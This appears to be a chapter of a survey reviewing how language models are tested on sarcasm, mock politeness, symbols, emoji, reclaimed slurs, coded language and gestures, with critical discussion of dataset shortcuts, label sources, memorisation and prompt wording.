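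The sarcasm classifiers of 2019, including some that had done well on hashtag or observer labels, did even worse on *iSarcasm* than the annotators. Authors' labels aren't the gold standard for every purpose, because authors know what they meant but not whether the text shows it. The labels can therefore include sarcasm that no reader could detect. Some people also decide that they were being sarcastic only after a remark is badly received.

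### Recognising the publication

Rishabh Misra and Prahal Arora used headlines from two publications, so they didn't need annotators. They counted every headline from The Onion, a satirical newspaper, as sarcastic and every headline from HuffPost, a news site, as serious. This produces a large dataset with hardly any spelling mistakes. But because the label always matches the publication, a model can label headlines correctly by recognising The Onion's style, without recognising sarcasm. The phrase "area man", for example, is a strong hint. A model trained on text from both websites may also have memorised where a particular headline appeared.

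The usual precaution in machine learning is to train a classifier on 80% of a dataset and test it on the other 20%. This can reveal that a classifier has merely memorised its training examples, but it can't reveal this problem, because The Onion's style is in both parts. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (Haroon, 2026) gives an extreme example from fake news in Urdu. In one dataset, the fake articles averaged 117 words and the real ones 35. Haroon trained XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model from 2019, on that dataset, and it did very well on held-out articles from the same source. Haroon then tested it on another dataset, in which both kinds of article averaged 160 to 170 words. It classified 99.7% of them as fake, although half were real.

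Sarcasm datasets contain similar giveaways. In one collection of forum posts that Haroon describes, sincere posts average 56 words and sarcastic ones 42. *Conditional Information Bottleneck for Multimodal Fusion* (2025) identifies the speaking character and the canned laughter as two more in MUStARD++, a widely used set of sitcom clips. A classifier can learn that a certain character is usually sarcastic without understanding any of the dialogue.

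These shortcuts complicate comparisons between trained classifiers and prompted LLMs. At a summer school in 2023, researchers gave ChatGPT 100 of the headlines, half of them from The Onion. The school's technical report, *Semantic Web and Creative AI* (2025), gives an accuracy of 71%, against 89.7% for a classifier that Misra and Arora had trained. ChatGPT's recall and precision imply that it found 28 of the 50 Onion headlines and wrongly flagged 7 of the others. Prompted models also trailed trained ones across the six datasets of *SarcasmBench* (2024). But the headline classifier could learn the house styles from thousands of labelled examples, while ChatGPT had to rely on the meaning of the word "sarcastic" and whatever it already knew, so some of the classifier's 19-point lead probably comes from knowledge of The Onion.

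A better test would mix satire from a publication the classifier has never seen with true but absurd headlines from serious newspapers, though these examples would be less convenient to collect.

### What speakers mean and what observers hear

Researchers can directly measure the gap between intended and perceived sarcasm if the same remark has labels for both. Jang and Frassinelli (2025), in *The Difficult Case of Intended and Perceived Sarcasm*, used a corpus of 7,036 replies to everyday situations. Speakers rated their own sarcasm and annoyance on a scale from 1 to 6. For each reply, four to six observers then rated how sarcastic and annoyed the speaker seemed.

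Speakers and observers sometimes disagree completely. Steve has spent half a year in Japan and now comments on every meal with something like "you know, in Japan, people do it this way." One person answered, "That's cool to hear!" The person who wrote it rated this reply 1, not at all sarcastic, and observers rated it 6. When Steve asked another person about plans for a date, they replied, "We're going for Malaysian and then a gig." That person rated their reply 6, and observers rated it 1. It's hard to see how the observers, or a model, could have done better with that reply.

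Observers' ratings were closer to the speakers' own when annoyed speakers were sarcastic and contented speakers weren't. Jang and Frassinelli tested whether the same was true of language models. They trained two small classifiers, BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019), on the corpus. They also prompted four small generative models from 2024, without examples or further training. They averaged the observers' ratings and counted a rating above 3.5 as sarcastic. The table gives macro F-scores for BERT and RoBERTa and F-scores for the two largest generative models, on replies where sarcasm and annoyance matched.

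| | Speakers' labels | Observers' labels |
|---|---|---|
| BERT (trained) | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| RoBERTa (trained) | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (prompted) | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (prompted) | 0.59 | 0.47 |

All four did worse when annoyance and sarcasm didn't match. On the replies in the table, the trained classifiers fit the observers better, and the generative models fit the speakers better. Jang and Frassinelli suggest that generative models take the speaker's perspective by default. To check whether their prompt had caused this, they told the two smallest models to judge the conversation as an outside observer would. The models didn't fit the observers' labels any better and kept writing about what the speaker was feeling.

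The observers' labels may be part of the explanation. An average of 3.6 can mean that every observer suspected a little sarcasm, or that half were sure of it and the other half saw none. The models did struggle when observers disagreed. One of the generative models scored 0.71 against observers' labels when the observers largely agreed and 0.53 when they didn't. Against speakers' labels, its scores on the same two groups were 0.70 and 0.58. Its answers therefore matched speakers' labels better than observers' labels only when the observers disagreed, and otherwise matched both about equally well. This looks more like an effect of unreliable observer labels than a sign that the model identifies with the speaker.

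Disagreement doesn't explain why the trained classifiers behave differently, though. Jang and Frassinelli argue that generative models are especially sensitive to disagreement, but BERT's scores show much the same pattern, falling from 0.80 to 0.57 on observers' labels and from 0.76 to 0.61 on speakers' labels.

Training is the more likely cause. An average over several observers is steadier than one person's rating of their own remark, so a classifier can learn to predict it more easily, whereas a prompted model isn't trained on either kind of label. Training Llama or Qwen on both would test this. The generative models were also small even for 2024, and the best models of December 2026 may not show the same pattern.

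### Sarcasm written by language models

Collecting and labelling real sarcasm takes time, so researchers increasingly have LLMs write it. Mahato, Mishra and Ghosh (2026), in *LLMs in Sarcasm Detection?*, warn that such tests can be nearly worthless. They found that models were almost perfectly accurate on synthetic sarcasm but did no better than random guessing on sarcasm written by people. They attribute this gap to a statistical signature in LLM-written text, which the models detected while remaining "semantically blind" to the cues that make something ironic.

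The signature is low entropy. Entropy measures how unpredictable the next word is:

H = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w)

Here p(w) is the probability of each possible next word w, and the sum runs over all of them. If only two words are possible and they are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit. If one of them has a probability of 90%, the entropy is 0.47 bits. LLMs tend to produce words to which they assign a high probability, so their text is usually more predictable than human text.

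Mahato and colleagues combine this entropy analysis with evidence from the geometry of the models' hidden states and from causal intervention. A hidden state is a list of thousands of numbers that represents a text inside the model. Researchers can treat each list as a point in space and check which texts lie close together. A model that relied on the signature would separate texts by how machine-like they were, with sarcasm making little difference. But a model could represent how machine-like a text is without using that information to answer, so causal intervention is the most important evidence. The researcher changes the suspected feature, keeps everything else as constant as possible, and sees whether the answer changes.

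A signature can only help if it differs between the two classes. If an LLM wrote the sarcastic items and people wrote the sincere ones, the dataset has the same flaw as the headlines, where the sarcastic items came from The Onion. If an LLM wrote both, the signature can only help if the LLM's sarcasm is more formulaic than its sincere writing. That is plausible, since a model asked for sarcasm may well begin many remarks with "Oh great, another".

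The abstract makes its claim about "models" in general, without naming any models or datasets. That claim would be false if it meant every LLM. OpenAI's o3 (2025) matched people on stories that Tamás and colleagues wrote, and GPT-4.1, also from 2025, reached 73% on Turkish forum posts. Both results are well above chance. The collapse is much more plausible for a model trained on synthetic sarcasm and then tested on sarcasm people wrote, as the Urdu news classifier was.

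Prompting without training should reduce the problem, because the model has no labelled training set from which to learn the signature. But demonstrations in the prompt could still reveal it, and machine-written sarcasm may be more obvious, so even a model that ignored the signature would score too well. One could test for the shortcut by giving the same model sarcastic and sincere remarks from both people and LLMs. If its answers depend on who wrote the remark, it is using the signature.

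Synthetic sarcasm still seems useful for training classifiers, though poorly suited to testing them. Majer and colleagues had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B (both 2024) write ironic and sarcastic tweets based on real ones. The synthetic tweets were less varied than real ones and easier for a classifier to learn, roughly as Mahato and colleagues would predict, but human annotators couldn't easily tell the two apart. Adding the synthetic tweets to the training data also improved a classifier's F-score on real, author-labelled tweets by up to about 0.10 for irony and 0.15 for sarcasm. It's unclear why this would have helped if the classifier had learned only to spot LLM-written text.

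### The same fault in audio

Speech gives a model more to work with, including more stereotypes. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hear What They Expect*, tested Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni, two models from 2025 that accept sound, on English sitcoms and Chinese stand-up comedy. They filtered out the audience's laughter first. Adding the audio to the transcript mostly made the models readier to answer "sarcastic". For Qwen3-Omni on the English clips, false alarms rose by 9.8% of all clips and misses fell by 7.5%. (The abstract states that audio did not improve the detection of true sarcasm, which is hard to square with the fall in misses.)

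The sincere clips that the models mistook for sarcasm tended to have a high pitch and irregular pauses. Those are poor cues, since the sarcastic lines in the English clips were lower in pitch than the sincere ones. To test whether the cues caused the errors, Chen and colleagues took sincere clips that the models had judged correctly, raised the pitch by 8.8% and lengthened the pauses. The models then called 19% to 41% of the Chinese clips and 34% to 61% of the English ones sarcastic. The same changes caused fewer errors in Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview (2025), on 5% to 17% of clips. The clips are performances by comedians and actors, so sarcasm in ordinary conversation may have a different pitch.

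### What the surrounding conversation adds

Most of these datasets present a remark with little or no context. In *SarcasTürk*, Metin, Yılmaz and colleagues (2026) measured how much context helps models detect sarcasm in real forum posts. Their dataset contains 1,515 entries from Ekşi Sözlük, a Turkish website where users post under shared titles. One entry reads, in translation, "I wish I could be in those children's shoes..." It sounds sincere until the reader learns that the children had asked for a playground and the municipality had put two benches in their schoolyard.

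Entries on the site don't form a chain of replies, so there is no previous message to show the model. Metin and colleagues picked 200 representative sentences from each title's discussion and had GPT-4.1 condense them into a paragraph of 40 to 70 words. They compared accuracy with and without that paragraph. They trained BERTurk, a small Turkish classifier, on the dataset and gave the other models only an instruction.

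| | Entry alone | Entry and context |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta, 2024) | 62% | 65% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI, 2024) | 63% | 67% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI, 2025) | 73% | 71% |
| BERTurk (2020, trained) | 73% | 76% |

With the extra paragraph of context, three models gained a few points, and the best of the prompted models lost two. If about half of the test entries are sarcastic, as in the full dataset, the published F-scores imply that context raised GPT-4.1's hit rate from roughly 85% to 90% and its false-alarm rate from roughly 40% to 50%. GPT-4.1 became more likely to label an entry sarcastic but no better at telling which entries were, since its sensitivity (d′) stayed at about 1.3. GPT-4o did improve, because its hit rate rose by about as much while its false-alarm rate stayed near 60%.

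After reading through GPT-4.1's errors, Metin and colleagues blamed the tone of the summaries. The summaries sound like an encyclopedia and the entries sound like people on the internet, and the model seemed to mistake the contrast for irony. Another, simpler reason may be that the prompt for writing the summaries includes an instruction to mention any humorous or sarcastic style in the discussion. If a summary mentions that users are joking about a topic, every entry under that title looks more likely to be sarcastic, including the sincere ones.

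The experiment probably underestimates the value of context, because its dataset favours sarcasm that is visible in the entry itself. Four researchers chose the first 1,000 entries without any summaries and avoided titles where readers would need context to notice the sarcasm. Two annotators later added 515 entries with the summaries in view, but they kept only those on which they agreed. The later round also added sincere entries containing the Turkish abbreviation for "see also", because it had appeared mostly in sarcastic entries and a classifier had started to treat it as a sign of sarcasm.

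### Polite insults in a television drama

The most recent results concern mock politeness, a close relative of sarcasm in which someone attacks another person in kind words. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, October 2026) presents a benchmark based on the Chinese series *Empresses in the Palace*. In one scene, a consort congratulates a pregnant rival: "Sister Fucha is truly blessed, with child in just a handful of days." Everyone at court knows that the Emperor has hardly visited the rival, so the consort is questioning who the father is. The Empress notices the insult, but another, less astute consort takes it for praise.

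Professional writers wrote these lines for an audience that was supposed to work out their meaning, so they fall somewhere between test stories and spontaneous speech. The labels come from 47 hours of video commentary in which a devoted analyst of the series explains what individual lines really mean, a source that none of the other datasets use. An LLM turned the commentary into labels, and Kang and colleagues found support for about two thirds of the 1,592 items in an English podcast or the original novel. Using an analyst's commentary suits mock politeness better than a vote among strangers would, because the insult may depend on events from many episodes ago. However, one person's interpretation shapes most of the answer key.

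In the multiple-choice questions, the model must identify the speaker's intention, what a particular listener privately concludes, and whether the politeness is genuine, mock or absent. In a further task, it describes every listener's reaction in its own words, and another LLM scores the answer. Kang and colleagues tested 34 models, and the table shows three from OpenAI.

| | GPT-4o (2024) | GPT-5 (2025) | GPT-6 Astra (2026) |
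|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's intention | 51.0% | 52.3% | 73.2% |
| One listener's conclusion | 50.4% | 51.7% | 79.6% |
| Type of politeness | 63.2% | 59.4% | 89.6% |
| All listeners' reactions | 39.0% | 49.5% | 58.4% |
| Overall | 49.3% | 52.3% | 73.5% |

GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score, just ahead of Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash with 72.3%. The large jump from GPT-5 shows how quickly findings about the models of 2024 and 2025 can go out of date. The 58% for listeners' reactions isn't comparable with the other scores, because it depends on how strictly the scoring model marks a free answer. Kang and colleagues report that changing the scoring model changes the absolute scores but hardly affects the ranking of the models. They give no human scores, so it's impossible to say whether 58% is a weakness.

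Several questions often concern the same line of dialogue, so a stricter measure, similar to pair accuracy, counts the lines for which a model answers every question correctly. GPT-5 answered 53% of these questions correctly on average, but got every question right for only 28% of the lines. Kimi-K2.6, an open model from 2026, scored 66% and 43%, so a model can evidently recognise an insult and still misjudge who noticed it.

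Because the series is famous, a model may also have read about its plot. Kang and colleagues renamed the characters in 508 items and left the dialogue and relationships unchanged. The average score of Qwen3.8-Max, a 2026 model from Alibaba, fell from 68% to 58%. New names shouldn't affect a reader who relies only on the scene, so around ten points of the model's score seem to have come from recognising the characters. Kang and colleagues don't report this test for GPT-6 Astra, and its 73.5% may also include some memory of the series.

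## Testing symbols and emoji whose meaning depends on context

A model can answer from memory even more easily about symbols than about a famous television series, so a test has to include symbols whose meaning comes from the context.

### Filling in "is a symbol of"

Guo, Hwa and Kovashka made an early attempt to test models on symbols in 2023, using one set of conventional symbols and one of situated symbols. The conventional set has 132 symbols from sources such as a dictionary of symbols and a teaching website. Many have several meanings, such as a lion for pride and power, so the set contains 536 pairs of symbol and meaning. The situated set has 530 pairs from advertisements, ten for each of 53 ideas such as danger and happiness. Annotators briefly described the object that carried the meaning in each advertisement. In one, "sandals that look like a butterfly" stand for freedom.

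The language models had to complete sentences containing "is a symbol of". For the advertisements, the researchers put either the bare noun ("sandal") or the whole description before this phrase, to measure how much the context helped. They ranked every idea on a fixed list by the probability the model gave it, and counted an item as correct if a right answer came first. The list had 333 ideas for the conventional symbols and 53 for the advertisements, so random guessing would rarely succeed.

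| | Conventional symbols | Advertisements, noun only | Advertisements, full description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 1.3% | 2.5% | 2.1% |
| Word2Vec (2013) | 5.3% | 18.4% | 14.5% |
| RoBERTa (2019) | 19.7% | 13.2% | 10.0% |
| GPT-J (2021) | 27.3% | 10.9% | 14.0% |

Word2Vec represents words that occur in similar surroundings as nearby points. The researchers picked the idea closest to the signifier rather than giving Word2Vec a sentence to complete. This crude method beat both language models on the advertisements but did much worse on the conventional symbols. Adding the description slightly helped GPT-J and slightly hurt RoBERTa.

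The comparison between the last two columns isn't quite fair because the test was harder with descriptions. The published percentages imply 530 items with descriptions but only about 266 without, one for each different noun. If a noun stands for speed in one advertisement and danger in another, either answer would count as correct when the noun appears alone, but only the meaning from the described advertisement counts when there is a description. This difference could hide some of any benefit from the descriptions.

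### Correcting for common words

Guo and colleagues suspected that the language models were choosing ideas that are common in text whatever the signifier was. "Love" is a likely word after "is a symbol of" even if nobody has said what the symbol is. To correct for this, they took the model's highest-ranked candidates and re-ranked them by

score(y) = log [p(y | x, t) / p(y | t)]

Here x is the signifier, t is the phrase "is a symbol of" and y is a candidate idea. The top of the fraction is the probability of the idea after the full sentence, and the bottom is its probability after the phrase alone. In a made-up example, a model has to say what a lake symbolises:

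| | With "a lake" | Phrase alone | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Love | 0.060 | 0.080 | 0.75 | −0.29 |
| Serenity | 0.030 | 0.005 | 6 | 1.79 |

Before the correction, "love" ranks first because it is twice as probable as "serenity". But mentioning a lake made "love" less likely and "serenity" six times more likely, so "serenity" ranks first on the corrected score. Re-ranking only the top candidates is sensible, because otherwise an absurd word could rank first by rising from almost impossible to very unlikely.

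On the advertisements without descriptions, the correction roughly doubled GPT-J's accuracy to 22% and raised RoBERTa's to 25%. With descriptions, they reached 23% and 26%. Their accuracy on conventional symbols rose by less than one percentage point. The correlation between how common an idea is and how highly GPT-J scored it went from 0.36 to −0.24, so the corrected scores slightly favoured rare words over common ones.

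The correction brought out associations that the model already had, so most of the improvement came from pairs that writers often mention together. Of the 16 pairs from advertisements with the strongest association, such as ornaments and Christmas, RoBERTa got 1 right before the correction and 11 after it. Of 116 pairs that had no obvious link and most needed interpreting, such as a giraffe and love, it got 4 right before and 5 after.

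Changing the phrase in the prompt could have a similar effect. For pairs such as makeup and beauty, replacing "is a symbol of" with "is used for" raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 6% to 23%. After correcting for common words, both phrases gave 21%. Guo and colleagues conclude that the correction makes a model less dependent on the prompt, which seems mostly right for RoBERTa. But GPT-J still gained nine points when "has the property of" replaced "is a symbol of" for pairs such as child and youth.

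They also gave people and models an easier version with four options. On conventional symbols, GPT-J, a fairly small model, scored 91% after the correction and people scored 77%. This lead isn't decisive, because the test probably had just 22 questions (all the percentages are multiples of 1/22), of which GPT-J got 20 right and people 17. On the advertisements with descriptions, people scored only 68%. A short description of one object often leaves out too much of the advertisement to settle what the object stands for, so a model's failure on such an item is weak evidence about its ability to use context.

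### Symbols in pictures

Models that accept images can see a whole advertisement or painting, but few tests cover what it symbolises. *Cultural Evaluations of Vision-Language Models Have a Lot to Learn* (Yadav, Tilton and colleagues, 2025) discusses a photograph of a rice cake from a widely used test of cultural knowledge. The test's questions cover the cake's name and when people in the Philippines usually sell it, but not whether it has any religious or cultural significance. *InsightVision* (2025), a Chinese benchmark, is an exception, with separate questions about what an image shows and what its symbols mean.

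Padó and Thomas (2025), in *Artwork Interpretation with Vision Language Models*, asked three models eight questions about each of 38 artworks, mostly paintings. The questions began with the type of artwork and moved on to the emotions it expressed. The seventh was "Does this artwork use a symbol to visualize emotion, and if it does, how?" The researchers hid the titles and judged the answers by hand, without computing scores. The models were LLaVA-Llama-8B and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, all small enough to run on a single graphics processor.

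The models described the pictures well and often recognised the emotions, but their answers about symbols were the least convincing. They nearly always said that an artwork used a symbol, and only the larger Qwen model ever said that one did not. After saying yes, they had to name a symbol, and mentioned things like posture or the contrast of light and shadow. Padó and Thomas object that these express an emotion directly, whereas a symbol has a second, conventional meaning. The models' tendency to report a symbol resembles the false alarms in tests of irony, and the yes/no form of the question may have encouraged it.

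The models had the most trouble with allegories. In Albrecht Dürer's engraving of Melancholy, a winged woman sits among tools, an hourglass and other objects, nearly all of which are symbolic. LLaVA described disarray and chaos, and gave the woman a halo that isn't there. The smaller Qwen model described an angel holding a baby. Both got the gloomy mood right. They had similar problems with an allegory by Giovanni Benedetto Castiglione.

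The models also had difficulty when a story changes what a picture means. Eugène Delacroix's painting of Medea, who kills her children in the Greek myth, shows her holding them and a dagger. The larger Qwen model described a "tender and intimate moment". The smaller one identified the weapon but still interpreted the painting as being about motherly love. A woman holding children conventionally stands for motherly love, so the models gave that default reading despite the dagger. Padó and Thomas also consider another explanation, that safety training made the models less likely to describe violence.

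Knowing more about art could even be a disadvantage. The larger Qwen model mistook Georges Seurat's painting of a circus sideshow for his more famous picture of people on the island of La Grande Jatte, and described a mixture of the two. Two allegories and three small models are not much evidence about vision-language models in general, and Padó and Thomas left out the largest models of 2025 because they can't be downloaded. Their examples are most useful for suggesting what a larger test should include.

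*Seeing Symbols, Missing Cultures* (Yu, Chu and colleagues, 2025) tests more models on a simpler task. Fire can mean celebration, ritual or danger, so the study showed nine models 67 pictures of fire festivals and 10 of emergencies such as wildfires. The prompt asked for "the cultural event or tradition shown in this image", which assumes there is one even when the picture shows an emergency. Despite this prompt, GPT-4o (2024) and Claude 4 Opus (2025) identified all ten emergencies correctly, and the weakest model identified seven. The paper nevertheless reports that models default to "fire equals festival".

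The models did much worse at naming less famous festivals. They all scored 0% on Huobajie, the torch festival of the Yi people in China, although Yu and colleagues also print an answer in which GPT-4o names it correctly. A model that can't name a festival lacks some cultural knowledge, but it may still understand what the fire means if told which festival it is looking at.

### One emoji in two contexts

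Emoji are convenient for testing this because one emoji can have several meanings, and a tester can change the context in a few words. *EMODIS* (Huang, Yu and Yi, 2026) has 1,000 items, each made up of a sentence containing an emoji, a question about it and two contexts that call for different answers.

In one item, a woman posts a bomb emoji after an announcement. In the first context, the news was shocking, so the emoji means explosive news. In the second, people have been discussing military action, so it means a real bomb. The model receives one context at a time, followed by the sentence and the question, and must answer in a single word or phrase. Three reviewers checked each item to make sure nobody could answer the question reliably from the sentence alone.

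Huang and colleagues calculate two kinds of accuracy:

question accuracy = (1/2N) Σ (aᵢ + bᵢ)

pair accuracy = (1/N) Σ aᵢbᵢ

N is the number of pairs. For pair i, aᵢ is 1 if the answer in the first context is right and 0 if wrong, and bᵢ is defined the same way for the second context. The product aᵢbᵢ is 1 only when both answers are right.

A model that always gives an emoji its most common meaning can score 50% on the first measure but 0% on the second, as can a model that calls every remark in the sarcasm stories sincere.

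| | Question accuracy | Pair accuracy | Only one answer right | Both answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | 75.2% | 58.8% | 32.8% | 8.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google, 2025) | 68.2% | 48.0% | 40.4% | 11.6% |
| People | 90.6% | 88.5% | 4.2% | 7.3% |

The last two columns are calculated from the first two. Each pair with only one right answer adds half a pair to question accuracy and nothing to pair accuracy, so the share of such pairs is twice the gap between the two figures. A model that uses the same reading for both questions in a pair gets exactly one right, so this error can account for at most a third of GPT-4's pairs and two fifths of Gemini's. When people made mistakes, they usually got both answers wrong, which looks more like the result of an unfamiliar emoji or a debatable answer key than a failure to notice the context.

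GPT-4 scored highest of the nine models. It was already old when the test came out, and none of the others is newer than Gemini 2.5, so the gap between models and people may well have closed by December 2026. Huang and colleagues don't specify which Gemini 2.5 model they used, although the name covers models of very different ability. Requiring a single word or phrase as the answer may also have lowered some models' scores, since it left no room for written reasoning.

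The models' accuracy varied with the kind of context. Gemini's pair accuracy was 63% when the answer depended on the timing or order of events, but 29% when it depended on the writer's attitude, such as whether a gesture showed sincere acceptance or dismissed what someone had said. GPT-4's accuracy fell less, from 65% to 54%, and people's stayed near 89%. The items about attitude are the closest to irony, because the reader has to decide whether a friendly sign is sincere.

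GPT-4 also judged whether each answer matched the key, including its own answers. This could have biased the results in its favor, but it seems to have done little harm. Huang and colleagues had people grade a sample of the answers, and GPT-4's pair accuracy in that sample was 59.6% by its own grading and 60.1% by theirs, so its grading did not inflate its score. GPT-4 and the human graders agreed less often about the weakest models, though still at least 90% of the time.

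### A score that doesn't add up

To test whether models react to context at all, Huang and colleagues calculated a third measure, "context awareness", the share of pairs in which a model gives different answers in the two contexts. GPT-4 scored 0.406. The researchers take such low scores as evidence that models often give the same answer whatever the context.

GPT-4's context awareness score can't be right as reported. The two correct answers in each pair always differ in meaning, so a model that gets both right must have given two different answers. GPT-4 got both right in 58.8% of pairs, so its score should be at least 0.588. The scores for Gemini (0.375, with a pair accuracy of 48.0%) and four other models are also impossibly low. The researchers may have used different items for this measure or treated different answers as equivalent, but they don't explain the discrepancy. Until someone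 does, it seems better to rely on the two accuracies.

"Output variability," another measure Huang and colleagues use, is how often an answer changes when they remove the context. They treat a higher score as better, but a perfect reader should score around 0.5. Without context, the reader would choose one of the two readings, which would match their answer in only one of the two contexts. Huang and colleagues also write that people score substantially higher than models, but people score 0.491 and GPT-4 scores 0.481. By this measure, GPT-4 responds to context about as much as people do.

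Simple counts give the best evidence for default readings. Huang and colleagues selected 82 cases involving three emoji (a red lantern, the performing-arts masks and an hourglass), half calling for a literal reading and half for a figurative one. GPT-4 gave 35 literal answers and 47 figurative ones, a difference small enough to be chance. LLaMA-7B, a small model from 2023, gave 11 literal answers and 71 figurative ones, so the weaker model defaulted strongly to the figurative meaning. A person who has seen an emoji mostly in jokes can likewise read it as figurative when it is meant literally.

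### Rating emoji for irony with no context

In *Irony in Emojis*, Zheng, Lyu and Luo (2025) showed GPT-4o (2024) a picture of one emoji at a time, with no sentence around it. They asked it to imagine being a social media user and to rate how likely it would be to use the emoji "if your intention is to express irony", from 1 (very unlikely) to 11 (very likely). GPT-4o rated each of the 82 emoji three times.

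The comparison scores came from posts on Weibo, a Chinese social network, which five students had rated for irony from 1 to 5. An emoji's score was the average rating of the posts that contained it. The kiss emoji, for instance, appeared in 27 posts. Of these, 23 were rated 1, two were rated 2 and two were rated 3, so its score was (23 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 2 × 3) / 27 = 1.22.

The Spearman correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and these scores was only 0.28. This measure compares two rankings, and is 1 if they are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. After the researchers converted GPT-4o's ratings to the same five-point scale, the average was 2.21, compared with 1.73 for the posts. They suggest that GPT-4o's training data may have contained too many ironic emoji, or that the model overgeneralises.

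The ratings measure how strongly GPT-4o associates an emoji with irony, much as "is a symbol of" measured how strongly it associated a rose with love. They don't test whether the model can interpret an ironic emoji, because a smirk isn't ironic or sincere until someone uses it, and the experiment shows no one using it. A model could be good at making these associations and bad at understanding emoji in posts, or the reverse.

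The comparison itself is also a problem, because GPT-4o rated how likely an ironic writer is to choose the emoji, while the Weibo scores measure how likely a post with the emoji is to be ironic. Suppose that a laughing face appears in 1,000 posts, 50 of them ironic, and a smirk in 20 posts, 10 of them ironic. Posts with the smirk are far more likely to be ironic (50% against 5%), but ironic writers use the laughing face five times as often. GPT-4o could therefore rank the two emoji correctly for the question it was given and still disagree with the Weibo scores.

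The Weibo scores also apply to whole posts, so an emoji gets a high score for appearing beside ironic words even if it adds no irony itself. GPT-4o's training text was mostly English, and people writing in English may use the same emoji differently. Any of these could explain a correlation of 0.28, so it isn't good evidence that GPT-4o misunderstands emoji. GPT-4o's higher average doesn't show that it overestimates irony either, because the two scales measure different things.

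Zheng and colleagues then added an age and a gender to the prompt, as in "Imagine you are a female social media user aged 20–34". Gender made almost no difference, but GPT-4o's irony ratings tended to fall as the stated age rose. Zheng and colleagues note that this fits earlier research in which younger people were better at recognising ironic emoji. However, recognising irony is different from using an emoji ironically, and the study had no ratings from Weibo users of different ages for comparison. The lower ratings might reflect how older people actually write, or they might reflect a stereotype about them.

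A better test would be to put the smirk emoji in two posts, one ironic and one sincere, and ask the model what each writer meant. To test the effect of the writer's age, the tester could attribute the same post to a teenager and to a pensioner, then compare the model's answers with what writers of those ages meant.

### Signs that depend on who uses them and who sees them

Some signs have one meaning for insiders and another for everyone else. The ideal test would change only the speaker or the audience. Recent studies come close, but most leave out an essential part.

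A slur that outsiders use to insult a group can express pride or friendship when members reclaim it among themselves. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested nine systems, including GPT-4o and the small models Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 (all 2024), on 300 posts from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026). Members of the groups concerned had labelled the posts. The systems' agreement with these labels ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so answering "reclaimed" every time would have been more accurate than nearly every system.

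However, the annotators were told to assume that the post's author belonged to the group, and Chance and Chang don't describe giving the models the same instruction. If the models didn't get it, some of the disagreement may come from the missing information, since the same post could be friendly from one author and hateful from another.

Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt helped some systems and hurt others. Google's ShieldGemma, a moderation model from 2024, improved the most, with its F-score rising from 0.45 to 0.64. Chance and Chang argue that it simply became more lenient, since its estimated probability of a violation fell for both kinds of post. The estimate fell more for the reclaimed posts (0.13) than for the derogatory ones (0.06), so the definitions may also have improved its judgment a little. The models' explanations changed more clearly and began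 to repeat the words of the definitions, even when explaining the opposite verdict.

Other insiders hide a meaning on purpose. Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, collected Chinese restaurant reviews that look harmless to the owner and to translation software. "Newspaper eat" is a translation of *bao chi*, which sounds like a hurried *bu hao chi*, "not tasty". Some reviewers use emoji for "spicy chicken" because the Chinese phrase, *la ji*, sounds like the word for trash. Three models from 2025, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, detected coded reviews with F-scores of 0.74 to 0.78. When DeepSeek had to identify the type of code, its F-score for emoji was only 0.42, though this was based on just 48 cases. Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, found that models detected coded language best when the prompt listed the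 ways people disguise meaning.

A reader can sometimes work out a code like this from its sound, but other signs make sense only to insiders. *ToxiTwitch* (2026) describes a test of emotes, the small custom pictures that viewers post in the chat on Twitch, a live-streaming site. Llama 3 8B (2024) correctly explained 93 of 100 emotes used across the site, but could describe only 72 of 318 from one streamer's channel and 145 of 736 from another's. Neither a model nor a person can be expected to explain an unfamiliar emote in isolation. It would be more interesting to know whether a model could infer the meaning from an evening's chat.

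The closest thing to a test that varies the audience is a study of hand gestures. Crossing your fingers is a way to wish someone luck in the United States, but it can be offensive in Vietnam, particularly to women. In *Mind the Gesture*, Yerukola, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) collected judgments of 25 gestures in 85 countries, covering 288 combinations of gesture and country. The annotators came from the region of the country they judged, but not always from the country itself.

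GPT-4o rated how offensive each pictured gesture was in a given country. It flagged 87% of the offensive gesture-country combinations, but also 58% of the harmless ones. This gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.9 and a strong bias (c of about −0.7) towards calling gestures offensive. Describing a scene, such as a man crossing his fingers at a women's gathering in Vietnam, increased this bias in the vision-language models overall, so they flagged more of both the offensive and the harmless gestures.

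Yerukola and colleagues also compared countries, using gestures that are harmless in the United States but offensive elsewhere. GPT-4o judged 86.7% of them correctly for the countries where they are offensive and 30% correctly for the United States, so it can't have been right about both countries for more than 30% of the gestures. For most gestures, it seems to have answered "offensive" whichever country the prompt named.

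GPT-4o called most gestures of this kind offensive when the prompt asked about offensiveness. But when the researchers asked questions that didn't mention offence, such as "Can I use this gesture to wish someone luck in Vietnam?", it wrongly approved the gesture 82.8% of the time.

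## How the wording of the instruction changes the score

As the gesture experiments show, a single question can give a one-sided picture of a model's mistakes.

Prompt sensitivity is how much a score varies when a tester changes the prompt but intends to keep the task the same. Some prompt changes may alter the task anyway.

| Change | Example | Is it still the same task? |
|---|---|---|
| Naming irony | "Was she being ironic?" instead of "What did she mean?" | No, because the model no longer has to think of irony itself |
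| Giving the model a role | "You are an expert at detecting sarcasm" | Usually, unless the role calls for a different judgment or a bad one |
| Fixing the answer format | Asking for a list, or for yes or no | Yes if only the layout changes, no if the available answers change |
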